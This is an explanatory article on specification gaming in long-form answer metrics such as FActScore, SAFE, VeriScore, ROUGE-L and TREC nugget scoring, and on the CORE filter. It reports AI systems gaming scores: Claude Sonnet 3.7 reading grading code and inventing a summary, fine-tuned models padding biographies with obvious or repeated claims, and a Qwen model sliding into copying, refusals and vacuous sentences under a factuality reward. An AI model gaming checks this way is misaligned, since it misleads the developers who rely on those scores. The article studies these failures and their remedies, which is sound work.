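# Specification gaming in long-form answer metrics: how length and detail scores can be exploited

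## How long-form answers are scored

Long-form answer metrics are procedures for grading the answers, from a few sentences to a few pages long, that language models write to open questions. Most of them count the true statements in an answer or the points it covers from a list. A high count usually goes with a good answer, but a bad answer can also get one. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, describes an extreme example in which a model answers every question with the same Wikipedia article. The article is accurate and detailed, so the model would score very high on both factuality and detail, even though it would be useless.

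The recited article is an example of specification gaming, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what its designers wanted it to capture. The term is older than the metrics. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare the behaviour to a student copying a classmate's homework, and they collected around 60 cases from AI systems. In one, a robot arm was meant to place a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block over instead.

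*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes two uses of the related term "reward hacking". Some writers apply it to any exploitation of a scoring function, while others reserve it for exploitation that a model learns during reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and shifts toward those that earn a higher numerical reward. The narrower use is more helpful for answer metrics because it specifies the cause, which is that the metric was the reward and training taught the model to exploit it. Specification gaming also includes exploitation that the model did not learn this way, or that no one can trace to training. In one test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise a set of articles, but the file for one article was empty. The model read the grading code, saw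 that the code checked only the format, and made up a summary.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe how scoring in all these cases compresses an answer's many qualities into one number, so very different answers can get the same score. Strong training toward that score then tends to find answers with a high score and low real quality, especially when such answers are easier to produce than good ones.

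### Why there is no answer key

Unlike an arithmetic test, a long-form question has no answer key, because many different texts can answer it well. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, define a long-form question as one that expresses a single information need and calls for several sentences of explanation, reasoning or description. They do not define it by answer length alone, because correct answers to the same question can differ in length. For example, one good explanation of how a vaccine works may take one paragraph and another may take four, with different examples and few phrases in common.

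Earlier metrics such as ROUGE and BLEU count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text written by a human, so a correct answer that is worded differently can score badly on both. Newer methods instead check an answer's statements one by one, ask another language model for a verdict, or grade against a checklist for the particular question.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

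The standard way to score factuality is to split an answer into claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and check each claim separately. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls any method of this kind decompose-then-verify. Splitting matters because a single sentence can contain both true and false information. When people checked ChatGPT's biographies against Wikipedia for *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), 40% of the sentences contained both supported and unsupported information.

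One sentence from their data shows the procedure. Asked for a biography of the entertainer Ylona Garcia, a model wrote that she had appeared in various television shows and named three. The first step is to extract the claims, and this sentence contains eight. The second is to find evidence, here in the English Wikipedia. In the third, the annotators labeled each claim. They used "Irrelevant" for claims that had no bearing on the request or merely elaborated on an earlier claim that failed.

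| Claim | Annotators' label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been in various television shows | supported |
| Garcia has been on *ASAP* | supported |
| The name *ASAP* is short for All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party | supported |
| *ASAP* is a television show | supported |
| Garcia has been in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | not supported |
| *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* is a television show | irrelevant |
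| Garcia has been in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television show | irrelevant |

The last step turns the labels into numbers. Let S be the number of claims the checker finds support for in its evidence source, and T the total number of claims. Factual precision is P = S/T, which is 4/8 or 50% for this sentence. Detail level is S, here 4. Chen and colleagues point out that detail level differs from length because invented statements make an answer longer without adding to S. A model's overall FActScore is its average P over the requests it does not decline.

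The Garcia sentence's score depends on how a metric treats its two irrelevant claims. Judging by its published averages, the human version of FActScore counts them in T. Across all of ChatGPT's biographies, annotators marked 50.0% supported, 27.5% not supported and 8.3% irrelevant, and the remaining 14.2% represents refusals. The reported score of 58.3% is 50.0 divided by 85.8, the sum of the three labels. A metric that discards irrelevant claims would give the Garcia sentence 4/6, or 67%. A metric without an "irrelevant" label would look for evidence that the two programmes are television shows, presumably find it, and give the sentence 6/8, or 75%, with a detail level of 6.

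Every claim also counts equally, which Min and colleagues list as an assumption. Two of the four supported claims are about *ASAP*, not Garcia. A third, that she has been in television shows, adds little to the fourth. Even with nobody gaming the metric, the splitting produced claims that a reader would hardly count as information about her.

A claim can also be true without counting as "supported". Min and colleagues checked 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support and found support for three elsewhere on the web.

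### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated it. In the automatic FActScore, one language model extracts every claim from the answer, and another marks each claim true or false using up to five passages from Wikipedia. For each of three systems, the best variant came within 1.4 percentage points of the human score. The automatic version drops the "irrelevant" label, but its passages come only from the page of the person in the question, which provides a rough relevance check. If an answer to a question about Garcia recited an article about the Eiffel Tower, Garcia's page would support almost none of its claims. The check is imperfect because the checking model sometimes accepts a claim based on its own assumptions, and it works only where each question has one obvious page.

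*Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which covers a wider range of subjects, along with LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics. Like FActScore, SAFE first extracts every claim from an answer. It then rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, because "she has appeared in *ASAP*" is no use as a search query. A relevance filter then removes claims that are irrelevant to the question, and these count toward neither S nor T. SAFE checks each remaining claim with several rounds of Google searches and labels it supported or not supported. On 16,011 claims from the FActScore biographies, SAFE agreed with human annotators 72% of the time, and in a sample of 100 disagreements, Wei and colleagues found SAFE right in 76.

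In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) argue against extracting every claim from a long answer. Much of a long answer is advice, opinion, analogy or hypothetical example, and a metric that tries to verify such material penalises the model for writing it. Splitting text too finely also turns one remark into several claims. From a text about Longwood House, SAFE extracted separate claims that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, among the best such museums, and among the best in the world. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe one event or state in the real world, and uses the neighbouring sentences to work out what a pronoun refers to. Three annotators compared the claims extracted by each method from 120 texts and preferred SAFE's in 26 of 360 judgments.

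VeriScore also uses Google Search, with up to ten results per claim, and labels each claim supported or unsupported. The unsupported label covers both claims that the results contradict and claims for which they are inconclusive. When people checked 320 claims in this way, they found support for 55%, a contradiction for only 2.8%, and inconclusive results for the rest. Supported claims tend to resemble encyclopaedia entries, while claims that connect one fact to another are often labelled unsupported because no single page states the connection. A model that lists well-documented facts therefore has an advantage over one that explains, even before any training on the metric.

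VeriScore has no relevance check, and Song and colleagues had two reasons for leaving it out. The first was that SAFE's relevance filter made mistakes. When they ran SAFE's extraction on five texts, the filter removed 11% of 211 claims, and they judged 58% of the removed claims to be relevant. Some of those judgments are debatable. For a question about what the insides of the most beautifully decorated castles looked like, the filter dropped the construction dates of a Sicilian castle that the answer had praised. Song and colleagues count this as an error, but a reader who wanted to know about the rooms might agree with the filter. The second reason was that off-topic answers, which the filter was meant to catch, did not occur in their experiments. But VeriScore was new, so none of the models they tested had trained against it, and the result is weak evidence about a model that has. An answer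 that recited an article on another topic would pass, because VeriScore checks claims against web search results without checking whether they are relevant.

*ElementCheck* (2026), which proposes a newer metric, still uses SAFE and VeriScore as baselines. Both methods can combine precision and detail into one score, F1@K. It is the harmonic mean of factual precision and a proxy for recall that reaches its maximum at K supported claims.

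### Judges and rubrics

An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares answers. Most commonly, it reads a question and two answers, one from the tested model and one from a reference model, and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of questions on which it picks the tested model's answer, so 50% means no overall preference. Chen and colleagues use GPT-4o as a judge to detect answers that are accurate but irrelevant, which claim counts can miss. They do not rely on it to check facts, because it can hallucinate too.

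Judges also have biases. Jahan and colleagues test whether judges prefer longer answers and whether the order of the answers affects their preference. Surplus length is a known problem in training too, and Wang and colleagues place it, along with flattery and formatting tricks, in the most common class of reward hacking. One remedy is a length adjustment, which removes the part of a score attributed to the answer's length.

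A rubric is a weighted list of criteria, written for one question, that a person or a model uses to grade an answer. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the usual formula, which adds up the points of the criteria that the answer meets, including negative points for faults such as unsafe advice, and divides the sum by the total positive points. Suppose a rubric has criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points and a penalty of 4 for a dangerous error. An answer that meets the first two criteria and makes the error scores (5 + 3 − 4)/10, or 40%.

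Rubrics make relevance count again, since somebody has decided in advance what the answer should contain. Their weakness is that many minor criteria can together outweigh the few important ones. *Autorubric* (2026) describes the rubrics of ResearcherBench, a set of 65 research questions with an average of 14.3 criteria each. Core findings carry a weight of 3, supporting points 2 and nice-to-have details 1. But only 14% of the criteria are core findings, while 51% are supporting points and 35% are nice-to-have details, so core findings account for less than a quarter of all the points. An answer could miss all of them and still score above 70% on a typical rubric.

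Overlapping criteria cause a different problem, which is that an answer can get credit for the same point more than once. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which one answer to a question about longer hours explained both the benefits and the drawbacks. A less informative answer scored higher because its recommendation satisfied three criteria that all described the same thing.

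### How a high score and a good answer come apart

The simplest way to raise factual precision is to add claims that are sure to be counted as supported. If an answer has S supported claims out of T, and the model adds m more supported claims, precision goes from S/T to (S + m)/(T + m), which is higher whenever the original answer contained an unsupported claim. Detail level goes from S to S + m. If 6 of 10 claims are supported, adding ten supported claims raises precision from 60% to 80% and detail level from 6 to 16. Both scores rise by the same amount whether or not the added claims are relevant. A supported claim that does not help answer the question is a filler claim.

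Filler can be unrelated to the question. In the FActScore data, a model asked for a biography of John Estes wrote a sentence about William Estes, the actor from the police drama *Blue Bloods*. The annotators marked all four of its claims irrelevant. A checker with web search and no relevance filter would probably mark all four as supported, giving the sentence a factual precision of 100%.

Obvious claims are on topic but tell the reader nothing, because they are true of almost any subject of the same kind. Jiang and colleagues give the example "Biden is a human" in a biography of Joe Biden. Repeating a safe fact, word for word or in paraphrase, makes it count several times unless the metric removes duplicates.

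Padding is harder to identify. It is material that goes beyond what the question calls for and serves to raise a count or reach a target, even if it is true, on topic and new to the reader. How much a question calls for is a matter of judgment, so people will disagree about where padding begins.

A model can raise its precision by leaving out whatever it is unsure of. An answer with only one claim has a precision of 100% if that claim is correct. Min and colleagues give a milder example, an accurate short biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. Factual precision does not penalize this omission. Min and colleagues recommend reporting it together with the share of refusals and the average number of claims per answer.

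### Cheating, drift and bias

Developers can inflate a score deliberately or unintentionally. A developer who wants to climb a leaderboard can cheat by instructing a model to state the obvious and repeat it. A developer who only wants better answers can also inflate the score by using the metric as the training reward, because the model drifts toward whatever the metric rewards. This happened to Chen and colleagues in some of their own training runs. A rule against cheating does not prevent this drift, so developers need a different reward or a second measure to catch it.

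A metric can favour one model over another even when nobody has optimised for it, because some models have habits that suit the score. PerplexityAI, a search-based system that Min and colleagues tested in 2023, often copied search results into its biographies whether or not they fitted the request. About a quarter of its biographies contained sentences that were irrelevant in their own right, against roughly 1% for ChatGPT. Any metric that gives credit for true but unrelated statements would have inflated its score. Factual precision can favour models that make few claims, because it measures the share of claims that are supported rather than the number. Min and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models of the time, both scored around 40%. Alpaca made about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna about 46, so Alpaca had roughly 7 supported claims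 and Vicuna 18.

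## Unrelated answers that scored well on word overlap: ELI5, 2021

Claim-based scoring has largely replaced word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE for measuring factuality. This older case is still useful because the researchers deliberately exploited the metric with obviously bad answers and published the scores beside those of real systems.

### How ROUGE-L compares two texts

The metric was ROUGE-L, which Lin proposed in *ROUGE* for grading summaries. It uses the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference text has m words, the answer has n words and the subsequence has L words, then recall is L/m and precision is L/n. Their equally weighted harmonic mean is 2L/(m + n).

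Lin's example uses "police killed the gunman" as the reference. The sentence "police kill the gunman" shares three words with it in order, so it scores 6/8, or 0.75. "The gunman kill police" shares only two in order and scores 0.5. The metric correctly gives this sentence the lower score, since it reverses who did the killing.

The same arithmetic can score a repeated question above a correct answer. Suppose someone asks "Why are most boats white?" and the reference answer is "Most boats are white because white reflects heat". An answer that repeats the question shares "most boats white" with the reference and scores 6/13, or 0.46. "Pale paint keeps the deck cool" gives the right explanation but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

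### The ELI5 task

*ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) is a dataset of about 270,000 threads from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask questions such as how jellyfish function without brains and others answer in simple language. The answers average 130 words. A model has to write a similar explanation, and ROUGE measures its word overlap with the Reddit users' answers.

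Fan and colleagues knew that most of these questions have several valid answers, but they still found ROUGE useful for ranking related models. A system that copied sentences from web pages answered the jellyfish question with a readable passage about nerve nets. A language model that wrote its own text gave a circular answer, saying of the nerve that "it is just a muscle but it has a nerve". Yet across the test questions, the language model averaged 20.5 on ROUGE-L (papers usually multiply the score by 100) and the copying system 17.5. One sample cannot settle which system was better overall, but the mismatch was a reason to examine the metric more closely.

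Researchers still use ELI5's questions, although the word-overlap metric has lost credibility. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) uses 10,444 of them for training and 1,056 for testing.

### Copying the question

In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a system that took first place on the public ELI5 leaderboard, then explained why this meant little. The system looked up Wikipedia passages and used them to write an answer. When they replaced those passages with random ones from Wikipedia, its ROUGE-L score only fell from 24.4 to 24.2, so the high score did not come from the information the system had looked up. Human readers also saw little difference: 40% preferred the answers written with the proper passages, 33% preferred those written with random ones, and 27% called it a tie.

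They then tested two trivial baselines, procedures that make no attempt at the task. One copied the question five times, and the other returned the answer to a random question from the training set. The table compares them with RAG and BART + DPR, two existing systems that also looked up documents before answering. Each score is the best match with any reference answer to that question. The test set's reference answers were hidden, so the human answers have only validation scores.

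| Answer | ROUGE-L, validation | ROUGE-L, test |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer from the training set | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Question copied five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 | – |

Copying the question as the answer scored higher than both existing systems, RAG and BART + DPR, on the validation set. On the test set, it scored higher than RAG and came within half a point of BART + DPR. Random answers scored slightly higher than RAG on both sets. Human answers scored about three points below Krishna and colleagues' system, although 68% of readers preferred the human answer and 14% preferred the system's. In interviews, readers said that both answers were often fluent but that one eventually went off topic.

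One example is a question about protecting electronics from solar flares. A human answer explaining that the metal container must conduct and have no gaps scored 18.6. An answer about fast lanes and slow lanes, picked at random from the training data, scored 19.4. The highest score, 24.8, went to a generated answer that kept repeating how expensive it is to shield electronics from solar flares.

The human scores are probably somewhat too low. As Krishna and colleagues point out, people on Reddit can read the earlier answers in a thread and may try to add something different, so the reference answers overlap less than independent ones would. This partly explains why human answers scored badly, but it doesn't explain why answers to other questions scored so well.

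### Why length and common words were enough

Any two passages of English share many words. Krishna and colleagues found a 40% overlap in single words between human ELI5 answers and random Wikipedia paragraphs. The overlap fell to 15% when they counted only nouns, names and numbers that were not in the question. Much of the overlap therefore comes from words like "the", "of" and "is", which ROUGE-L counts the same as topic words. An off-topic answer from the same forum also matches in style, and a copy of the question contains words about the topic.

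Length matters because a short answer cannot match much of a long reference. By the formula above, an 18-word answer can score at most 36/148, or 24 out of 100, against a 130-word reference, even if all its words match. Krishna and colleagues tested the effect by cutting their system's answers short. The full answers averaged 187 tokens (words or pieces of words) and scored 24.4. The first half of each answer scored 23.4, and the first tenth scored 17.4.

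Krishna and colleagues also repeated the first tenth until it was as long as the original answer, which raised its score only from 17.4 to 18.2. Repetition alone therefore helped little, and most of the benefit of length came from new words, each of which gave another chance of a match. The existing systems may have scored lower partly because their answers were too short. The researchers could not see those answers, but answers from a public demonstration of a similar model averaged 59 words.

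The metric also had a narrow range. Even the two most similar human answers to a question scored only 26.2 against each other on average, about six points more than the copied question. Length alone can move the score by several points, so the metric cannot separate good answers from bad ones.

### What Krishna and colleagues recommended

They advised researchers to stop using ROUGE-L for this task. One possible replacement was to score each sentence and combine the results, with penalties for repetitive and very short answers. Another was to use metrics trained to recognise similar meaning. A third was to check factual correctness, as FActScore and its successors did. They also wanted researchers to rerun any retrieval system with random documents, as they had done, to see whether it uses what it retrieves.

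"Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering" describes human evaluation as necessary but hard. The study's judges were mostly computer science students, who took about two minutes per pair of answers and often did not know enough about the topic to judge correctness. The paper therefore recommends giving human judges simpler tasks, such as showing them one sentence at a time.

### An older remedy: nuggets and a length allowance

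A scoring method that dealt with some of these problems already existed. In 2003 the question-answering track of TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), included 50 "definition" questions such as "Who is Aaron Copland?". Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* describes the procedure, which was the same in 2003 and 2004. A human assessor read all the systems' responses, listed the facts worth reporting, called "nuggets", and marked some of them as vital. The assessor then noted which nuggets each response contained, whatever the wording, and counted repeated nuggets only once.

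This gives recall, but a system could get perfect recall by returning the entire document collection, as Voorhees observed in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* after a pilot study. Measuring precision would counter this, but it requires the total number of facts in a response, which the assessors found too hard to count. Voorhees used length instead. Each nugget found added 100 characters, not counting spaces, to the response's allowance, and text beyond the total allowance lowered precision.

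Let R be the number of vital nuggets on the list, r the number of vital nuggets in the response, a the number of other listed nuggets in it, and l its length in characters. Then:

- recall = r/R
- allowance = 100 × (r + a)
- precision = 1 if l is within the allowance, and allowance/l otherwise
- F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The number β sets how much more recall matters than precision, and in 2003 it was 5.

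Voorhees gives an example response to the question "Who is Christopher Reeve?" The assessor's list had three vital nuggets (actor, accident, treatment) and three others. The response contained two vital nuggets and one other, so its recall was 2/3 and its allowance was 300 characters. It was only about 170 characters long, so its precision was 1 and its F was 0.68. The table shows how this score would change if the system padded the response to 3,000 characters, first without any more nuggets and then with the missing vital nugget included in the padding.

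| Response | Recall | Precision | F, β = 5 | F, β = 3 | F, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, about 170 characters | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 3,000 characters, no new nugget | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| 3,000 characters, one more vital nugget | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.24 |

Pure padding lowers a response's score at every setting of β. But at β = 5, adding nearly 3,000 characters of text raises the score if the text includes one more vital fact. The same addition does not raise the score at β = 3.

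This weakness showed up in the first year. In *TREC2003 QA at BBN*, Xu, Licuanan and Weischedel describe a baseline they submitted alongside their real entries. It collected sentences that mentioned the person or thing in the question, skipped any that mostly repeated earlier words, and stopped at about 4,000 characters. NIST's assessors gave it an F of 0.49, higher than any other team's entry. Xu and colleagues, whose best system scored 0.555, suggested that either the field was still immature or the long answers had "fooled" the score.

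Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin (2004) provide evidence for the second explanation in *Answering Definition Questions Using Multiple Knowledge Sources*. Their system scored 0.309 with answers averaging 620 characters, while the winning answers averaged 2,059. When they recalculated the scores with β = 1, their system scored almost the same as the winner and clearly beat the baseline. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006) report in *Methods for Automatically Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* that the organisers later decided a β of 5 favoured recall too heavily and lowered it to 3 for 2004.

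The nugget score stopped the two tricks that worked on ELI5. A random answer about another subject and a copied question both score zero because neither contains any listed nuggets. Repeating a fact doesn't raise the score. Filler goes without penalty only while the response stays within the length allowance. The Reeve response had about 130 characters to spare, so it wasn't penalized for including the useless fragment "the name attraction".

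Scores depended on which facts the assessor had listed. Hildebrandt and colleagues' system reported that simple formulas can describe fractals, which is one of the most important things about them, but the fact was not on the assessor's list, so it counted as surplus text. A response without any vital nugget scored zero, however many other nuggets it contained. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, found that the median score was zero on 22 of the 50 questions in 2003. They proposed weighting each nugget by the number of assessors who considered it vital, and with four or more assessors the number of questions with a median of zero fell to 17. Someone still had to write a list for every question and read every response, although recent metrics have returned to fact lists to measure recall.

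### What a trivial baseline can test

Researchers usually defend a metric by showing that it ranks systems much as people do, and ROUGE can do this. Lin and Demner-Fushman ranked the 54 entries of TREC 2003 with a version of ROUGE that counts single words, using the nuggets as the reference text. The agreement with the official ranking was 0.84, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 is what chance would give. But all of those entries were built to answer the questions, so the agreement is poor evidence of how well ROUGE would score a system that was not.

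A trivial baseline directly tests whether a high word-overlap score depends on answering the question. If an answer produced without any attempt at the question scores about as well as a real system's, then a system can score well without answering the question. The test is easy to run because copying a question takes no model.

The baseline has to suit the metric, however. Copying the question would score almost nothing on a claim-based metric, because a question asserts very little. A random answer, the other ELI5 baseline, scored well below the best system on ROUGE-L, but if accurate, it could get full marks for precision from a claim-based metric that doesn't check relevance.

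## Obvious and repeated facts that raise factual precision: CORE, 2024

Factual precision does not measure how informative an answer's supported claims are. Jiang and colleagues showed that a model can easily inflate its FActScore by paraphrasing trivially true claims. When they asked GPT-3.5 for a biography of the French footballer Adil Rami, it described his position, style of play, move to AC Milan and charity work, and the answer got a FActScore of 81.5%. They then asked for something obviously true about Rami, repeated several times in different words. The model answered that he is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and plays in a football league.

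### Training models to state the obvious

The second Rami answer depended on an unusual prompt. Jiang and colleagues also trained models to write this way when asked for an ordinary biography. They began with sample texts about five people, written in two styles. The uninformative style uses statements that are true of almost anyone, such as that Rami has a life, can move and has achieved something. The repetitive style restates one fact. For example, the sample about Emmett Skilton uses 20 sentences to say that he comes from New Zealand.

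Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote texts imitating these samples about roughly a thousand people with Wikipedia pages, from the famous to the obscure. The researchers fine-tuned two models on these texts, Mistral-7B itself and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. FActScore was never the training reward, so the experiment shows that a model can game the metric, but not that a model rewarded for its FActScore would learn to do so.

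Mistral's ordinary biographies averaged 54.0% on FActScore. After fine-tuning, its uninformative biographies averaged 83.0% and its repetitive ones 78.0%. GPT-2 reached 82.2% with uninformative text but 35.4% with repetitive text.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 did badly at repetition because this style requires some knowledge of the subject. "Song Kang has a name" is true whoever Song Kang is, but a repetitive biography needs one specific fact. If that fact is wrong, so are all its paraphrases, so each biography scores close to either 100% or zero. The average score is therefore roughly the share of people for whom the model picked a true fact, which for GPT-2 would be about one in three. GPT-2's repetitive texts about geographic topics scored much higher, at 80.7%, perhaps because a place's name often indicates what kind of place it is.

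Uninformative text also inflated scores on SAFE, despite its relevance filter. Mistral's score rose from 61.7% for ordinary biographies to 84.8% for uninformative ones. The filter did not remove obvious facts about the right person, such as "Adil Rami exists", because they are relevant.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues extracted the supported claims from good biographies, had GPT-3.5 falsify about half of them, and had GPT-4o merge the claims into a readable text. They then appended filler sentences from the fine-tuned models to raise the scores. With fewer than ten added sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher on FActScore than the clean ones.

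### How CORE selects claims

The remedy, CORE, is a filter between the step that splits an answer into claims and the step that checks them. It can be added to any decompose-then-verify metric.

CORE first gives each claim a weight for how surprising it is. The user supplies a list of "bleached" claims, which are statements that are very likely to be true of anything in the domain. For biographies, Jiang and colleagues used nine, including that the person exists, breathes and is known to somebody. An entailment model, which is trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, then estimates the probability p(c | h) that claim c is true given each bleached claim h. The weight is

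w(c) = min over h of −log p(c | h)

A claim c gets a weight of 0 if any bleached claim makes it certain, and less predictable claims get higher weights. CORE then subtracts a small constant from every weight, which puts the obvious claims slightly below zero. A second entailment model catches obvious claims that the first one missed.

The next step is to choose a set of claims. Let x be 1 for each claim in the set and 0 for the others. CORE looks for the set with the highest total weight, Σ w·x, that meets two conditions:

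- No claim in the set entails another. Paraphrases entail each other, so at most one of them can stay.
- At least a chosen share of the selected claims follow from the sentences they came from. This guards against claims that the splitting step made up.

The metric then checks only the selected claims and computes factual precision as usual.

Suppose an answer about the astronaut Michael Collins contains the five claims below. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and the weights use natural logarithms.

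| Claim | Probability given bleached claims | Weight | True? | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins exists | 1.00 | just below 0 | yes | no |
| Collins was a pilot | 0.10 | 2.3 | yes | no |
| Collins was the Command Module Pilot of Apollo 11 | 0.01 | 4.6 | yes | yes |
| Collins was born in Rome | 0.02 | 3.9 | yes | yes |
| Collins walked on the Moon | 0.01 | 4.6 | no | yes |

Without CORE, four of the five claims are supported, so precision is 80%. CORE drops the first claim because including it would lower the total weight. The third claim entails the second, so CORE can keep only one of them, and it keeps the third because that claim has the higher weight. The selected set has a total weight of 13.1, and two of its three claims are supported, so precision falls to 67%. If the answer also included ten paraphrases of "Collins was a pilot", ordinary precision would rise to 14/15, or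 93%, while precision with CORE would stay at 67%.

The weights also keep a model from earning credit by listing every possibility. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an answer that a coin lands both heads and tails. If a metric splits this into two claims, one of them must be true, and the answer scores 50%. CORE scores the combined claim instead, because its improbability gives it more weight than the two halves together. That claim is false, so the answer scores zero.

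### What changed with CORE

The table gives average factual precision, in percent, before and after Jiang and colleagues added CORE.

| Topic and metric | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, uninformative | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, uninformative | GPT-2, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 | 82.2 → 0.7 | 35.4 → 5.4 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 | 70.3 → 0.4 | 36.0 → 4.4 |
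| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 | 87.1 → 3.4 | 72.7 → 1.0 |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 | 75.8 → 1.7 | 80.7 → 1.2 |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.2 | 87.3 → 1.8 | 49.5 → 0.0 | 39.5 → 0.1 |

Ordinary text now scores higher than the gamed text in every row, and the corrupted biographies no longer overtake the clean ones, however much filler they contain. Most of GPT-2's uninformative statements are true, but CORE removes them before the count, so a score close to zero does not mean that a text is false.

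Scores for ordinary answers fell little except in medicine, where they fell by 12 points. The medical answers may have been repetitive, or CORE may have removed useful claims. The experiment cannot show which, because Jiang and colleagues did not compare the scores with human judgments.

CORE also depends on its entailment models. If a model misses a paraphrase, the same fact is counted twice, and if it mistakes two different facts for duplicates, one of them is left out of the count. Scores from three different entailment models correlated at 0.98 or higher, which suggests the choice of model matters little. But this comparison used ordinary biographies, and deliberately repetitive ones would have been a harder test.

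Another limit is that CORE uses its weights only to select claims, then counts every selected claim equally. A claim only slightly more specific than the bleached claims counts as much as a rare fact, so a model could fill an answer with distinct, nearly obvious statements. Jiang and colleagues say that CORE cannot guarantee protection against every form of gaming.

A surprising fact is not necessarily useful. Unrelated facts can be very surprising, and CORE excludes them only with an optional relevance check. Even a relevant, surprising claim may not answer the question. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, give the example of a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to. They deleted the sentence that identified him as Apache from the answer and kept the rest, including the detail that he was not a hereditary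 chief.

One test used answers to 6,733 questions, removing the most important fact in one version and falsifying it in another. For questions with a single correct answer, the average FActScore was 82.6% for the original answers, 82.8% without the key fact and 76.6% with a false one. An alternative metric uses a language model to label the claims that are vital to the question and computes precision only for those. This score fell from 72.8% to 48.7% when the key fact was false, but hardly changed when it was missing. Detecting a missing fact requires a list of what the answer should contain.

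### Later tests and newer models

These percentages are now mainly of historical interest, since both fine-tuned models are long out of date. Mistral-7B also did the splitting and checking, so a stronger checker might produce different scores. Later tests of CORE seem to be rare. *DnDScore* (2024), which compares ways of splitting biographies into claims and adding context to them, uses CORE to remove duplicates. Most scores changed by less than two percent, and the largest change was a drop of almost four percent. Those biographies were not written to game the metric, so the result is better evidence of CORE's effect on normal text than of its resistance to gaming.

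In the more recent *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) looked for obvious statements after training Qwen3.5-9B with a factuality reward. The model answered questions from passages it was given, and its reward was the share of its sentences that the passages supported. They called a sentence vacuous if the checker accepted it given only the question, as with "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The table shows the results on one set of questions. Exact match measures how often the answers contained the expected short answers.

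| Training | Reward | Text copied from passages | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward only | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Reward with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The model learned this behaviour from the reward, so it is reward hacking in the narrow sense. With the plain reward, the model mostly copied short pieces of the passages. When Pham and colleagues penalised copying, it switched to refusals and vacuous sentences. The shares of refusals and vacuous sentences are so close that the checker probably counted many refusals as vacuous.

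Their remedy gives a sentence credit only if it is not copied, is not vacuous and has support in the passages. It also compares each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question, so that a vacuous sentence cannot benefit from being in a good answer. Across five question sets, training reduced the average share of vacuous sentences from 27.9% to 13.3%, while answers grew slightly longer. Without the vacuity test, the share fell only to 19.1%. On one set of expert-written questions, leaving the test out also raised the error rate of the sentences the model wrote itself from 3.7% to 7.5%.

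The vacuity test has the same purpose as CORE's bleached claims but doesn't require a handwritten list for each domain. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) addresses the problem earlier, when a model splits the text into claims. It gives trivial claims no credit for clarity, so "James was born in 1998" should not become "James was born" and "1998 exists".

### Phrases with no content

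Some automatic metrics can be gamed without any facts. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, studied metrics that score how well a summary agrees with its source document. They looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the summaries each metric scored highest, which led them to the sentence fragment "the document discusses". They also tried a sentence asserting that the summary follows from the document.

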